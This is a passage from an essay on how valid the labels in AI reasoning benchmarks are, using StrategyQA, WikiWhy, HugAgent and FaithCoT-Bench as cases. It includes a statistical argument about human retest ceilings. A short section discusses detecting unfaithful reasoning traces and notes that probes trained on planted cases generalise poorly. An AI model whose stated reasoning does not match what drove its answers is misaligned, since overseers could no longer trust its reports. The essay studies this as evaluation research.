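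Li and colleagues also dropped participants whose causal networks had too few concepts, which is similar to selection bias. People with one or two simple reasons may be easier to predict, in which case the published scores are too low for the population. The retest counted only people whose background answers matched on both occasions. People who answer carefully about their background probably answer carefully about policy too, so this filter probably raised the human score.

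HugAgent's missing ratings resemble selective labels. After each surveillance scenario, participants rated only the three to five reasons that the researchers considered most relevant, so the labels don't record whether the scenario changed how much any other reason mattered. HugAgent has no close counterpart to confounding, because it does not estimate the effect of a treatment from past decisions.

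### Errors and checks for each kind of label

| Label | Construct | Observed proxy | Main source of error | Available check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotated steps | A sound route from facts to an answer | A worker's list of single-step questions | Other sound routes, and assumptions the worker did not state | Judge each step on its merits, and have a second worker decompose the question |
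| Reference explanations | Understanding of why something happened | A worker's written explanation | Good explanations that differ from the reference | Have people grade explanations without seeing the reference |
| Self-reports | A person's beliefs and reasons | Ratings and interview answers | Rationalisation, and ideas that the questions suggest | Compare stated reasons with many choices by the same person |
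| Truth by construction | The computation behind an output | A fact, hint or edit that researchers planted | The model may not have used it, and ordinary cases may differ | Repeat the test without the planted item, then try other kinds of case |
| Behavioural tests | What a model's answers depend on | Its answers to altered questions | Alterations that change too much, and different processes that give the same answers | Find questions on which rival accounts predict different answers |

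Consistency is the easiest property to compare, although the published figures use different scales. Annotators judging model-written steps agreed at 0.49 on facts and 0.46 on logic, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. HugAgent's participants repeated 84.84% of their answers on the inference task, which is about 0.70 on the same scale, given two options and 50% agreement by chance.

Self-reports therefore look more consistent, but people agree with themselves more easily than with strangers, and some may have remembered what they said two weeks earlier. WikiWhy has only one reference per entry, so it doesn't measure how closely two writers would agree. Planted facts don't guarantee consistency either, because models vary between attempts, as Llama did in the hint experiment.

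### How a model could beat the human ceiling

The test-retest ceiling is not an upper bound for models, although Li and colleagues use it as one. They argue that a second round of answers directly measures how consistent a person is, which is a good reason to report the figure. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows why the figure is not an upper bound.

Suppose a participant has a settled belief about each two-option question, and each report matches that belief with probability r. If errors are independent on the two occasions and equally likely in both directions, the reports agree when both are right or both are wrong. The agreement a is

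a = r² + (1 − r)²

and, if reports are right more often than not,

r = ½ [1 + √(2a − 1)]

For a = 0.8484, r is about 0.917. A model that predicted every settled belief correctly would therefore match about 92% of the recorded answers, seven points above the "ceiling". The participants score lower because both of their reports contain errors, whereas the model would lose points only for errors in the recorded one.

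The best inference score, 77.57% for Qwen-plus, is therefore 14 points below what a perfect model would get, though only seven points below the retest score. A similar correction applies to updates. If errors in the ratings are roughly normal, the average gap between two reports is √2 times the average gap between one report and the settled rating. Since the participants' average error was 0.68, a model that knew the settled ratings would have an average error of about 0.48.

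The retest sample has 13 people, too few to estimate agreement precisely. If they were typical, they would have answered only about 86 inference questions between them. The 95% interval for agreement is 80.00% to 89.68%, which puts r between 89% and 95%. The models' scores come from all 54 participants, so it would be fairer to score the models on the same 13.

The independence assumption could also be wrong. People who remember a careless answer and repeat it will look more accurate than they are, which makes r too high. Real changes of mind make r too low, because someone who changes their view during the 14 days lowers the agreement without making their first answer, the only one the model has to predict, any harder to predict.

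A rationalisation that someone repeats on both occasions leaves the agreement untouched. Suppose, purely for illustration, that participants misstate what moves them on 20% of the questions, and are as consistent about those as about the rest. The retest score would still be 84.84%. But a model that knew what really moved them would match only

0.8 × 0.917 + 0.2 × 0.083 ≈ 0.75

of the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.04%. A model that understood the participants perfectly could thus rank below one that had learned to expect their rationalisations.

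### Reliability as a limit on validity

Psychologists have a general rule about this. Let a measurement X be the sum of a stable part T and random error E, and let its reliability ρ be the share of the variation in X that comes from T. If E is unrelated to the construct C, then

|correlation of X with C| ≤ √ρ

If HugAgent's two answers are equally common, the correlation between the two rounds is 2a − 1, or about 0.70. The labels can then correlate with any construct at no more than √0.70, or about 0.83. This limit is the retest formula in another form, because √(2a − 1) equals 2r − 1.

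Averaging the judgements of more annotators can raise this limit. If we treat an agreement of 0.49 between single annotators as a correlation, ρ, the limit for one annotator's judgements is √0.49 = 0.70. The average of k annotators has a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). For five annotators this is 0.83, which raises the limit to 0.91. HugAgent cannot add annotators because its labels are the participant's own beliefs, but it could ask the participant on more occasions.

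The rule gives only an upper limit, and adding annotators cannot correct a mistake that they all make.

### What a perfect score would leave unknown

The Oracle Test, which asks what concerns would remain if a system predicted the proxy perfectly, also applies to reasoning labels. A model that reproduced every StrategyQA decomposition could write the steps an annotator would write, but nobody would know whether it used those steps to reach its own answers, or whether it would notice that an annotator had misread a question. A model that reproduced every WikiWhy reference would, for example, repeat a crowdworker's guess about why Stephen Chbosky turned down a film, which wouldn't show whether the guess was right.

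A perfect HugAgent model would be valuable to anyone who wanted to forecast survey answers, because the ratings are what they want to predict. A city planning to install cameras would still not know whether people would react to the real policy as they said they would, or whether easing their privacy concerns would change their support.

When labels are true by construction, the perfect system is usually a detector that recognises every planted case. But there is serious doubt about whether unfaithful traces in ordinary use resemble the planted ones, because a probe that did very well on BonaFide's constructed labels did worse than chance on expert-labelled logic questions. The experts' labels may partly explain that result.

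Behavioural tests leave the least uncertainty for someone who only wants to know what a model will do. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the test still has reason to worry, because two processes that gave the same answers in the test could give different answers for new patients.

### Standards for validity in AI benchmarks

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 items from 52 studies that recommend evaluation practices, though the studies meant very different things by "evaluation". NIST, the US standards agency, requested comments on draft guidance by 31 March 2026. Its request, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

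Bean and colleagues give eight recommendations, the first of which is to define precisely what a benchmark measures. In their review, 78.2% of benchmark articles defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. They suggest that where researchers cannot agree on what reasoning is, benchmark designers can at least specify what doesn't count, such as repeating a memorised answer.

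They also recommend separately measuring the other skills a test requires. If a reasoning test requires world knowledge, its makers should test that knowledge first and adjust the scores. Researchers can do a version of this with StrategyQA by testing a model with and without the dataset's recorded facts, as He and colleagues did with UnifiedQA.

Bean and colleagues' worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that developers often use to test reasoning. They consider it generally valid for that kind of mathematics. But GSM8K's creators attribute its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, without separating the two, and they did not analyse the errors that models make. Models also do markedly worse on new problems of the same type, probably because the originals leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues ask for more clarity when people treat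 GSM8K scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

This verdict is more useful than the one in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which argues that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack evidence for validity. A benchmark that is poor evidence for a broad claim can still be good evidence for a narrow one.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that could support a broader claim. Content validity means that the test covers the whole construct, not only the part that is easy to score. Criterion validity means that scores correlate with an external standard. Convergent evidence is correlation with related measures, and discriminant evidence is a lack of correlation with unrelated ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* calls convergent and discriminant validity the core of the original idea.

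By these standards, the evidence for expert labels of faithfulness is weak. The faithfulness of a trace should be separate from the correctness of its answer, but correctness alone predicted the experts' labels fairly well, which is poor discriminant evidence. Some of that link could be real, if models are more often unfaithful when they are wrong. The convergent evidence is mixed, because the detectors that did best on BonaFide were often not the best on the experts' labels.

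Agreement between measures is most persuasive when they use different methods. A strong test would score the answers, check the reasoning steps, and see whether altering the facts changes the answers as it should, all on the same set of questions. In Bean and colleagues' review, 35.2% of articles compared their benchmark with others that measure similar abilities.

Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to evaluate the process instead of only the answer, but this replaces one measuring instrument with another. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) examines a scheme in which one language model grades another's cognition on nine dimensions. The grader makes six judgements on each dimension, or 54 in all, and supplies evidence, reasoning and a confidence score. The paper's premise is that a sound theory of what to measure does not guarantee a working instrument.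 The grader therefore needs validating, as did the experts who labelled traces for FaithCoT-Bench.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. NIST's *New Report* introduces a 2026 publication on statistical models for evaluating AI. Such models can show whether the gap between two HugAgent scores is larger than chance would produce, but they can't show whether a participant's rating of privacy reflects what influenced them.

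*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that benchmark makers should publish results for each question, because total scores give too little evidence about what they mean. For example, outsiders could find the mix-up in FaithCoT-Bench's label codes only by checking individual traces against the answer key.
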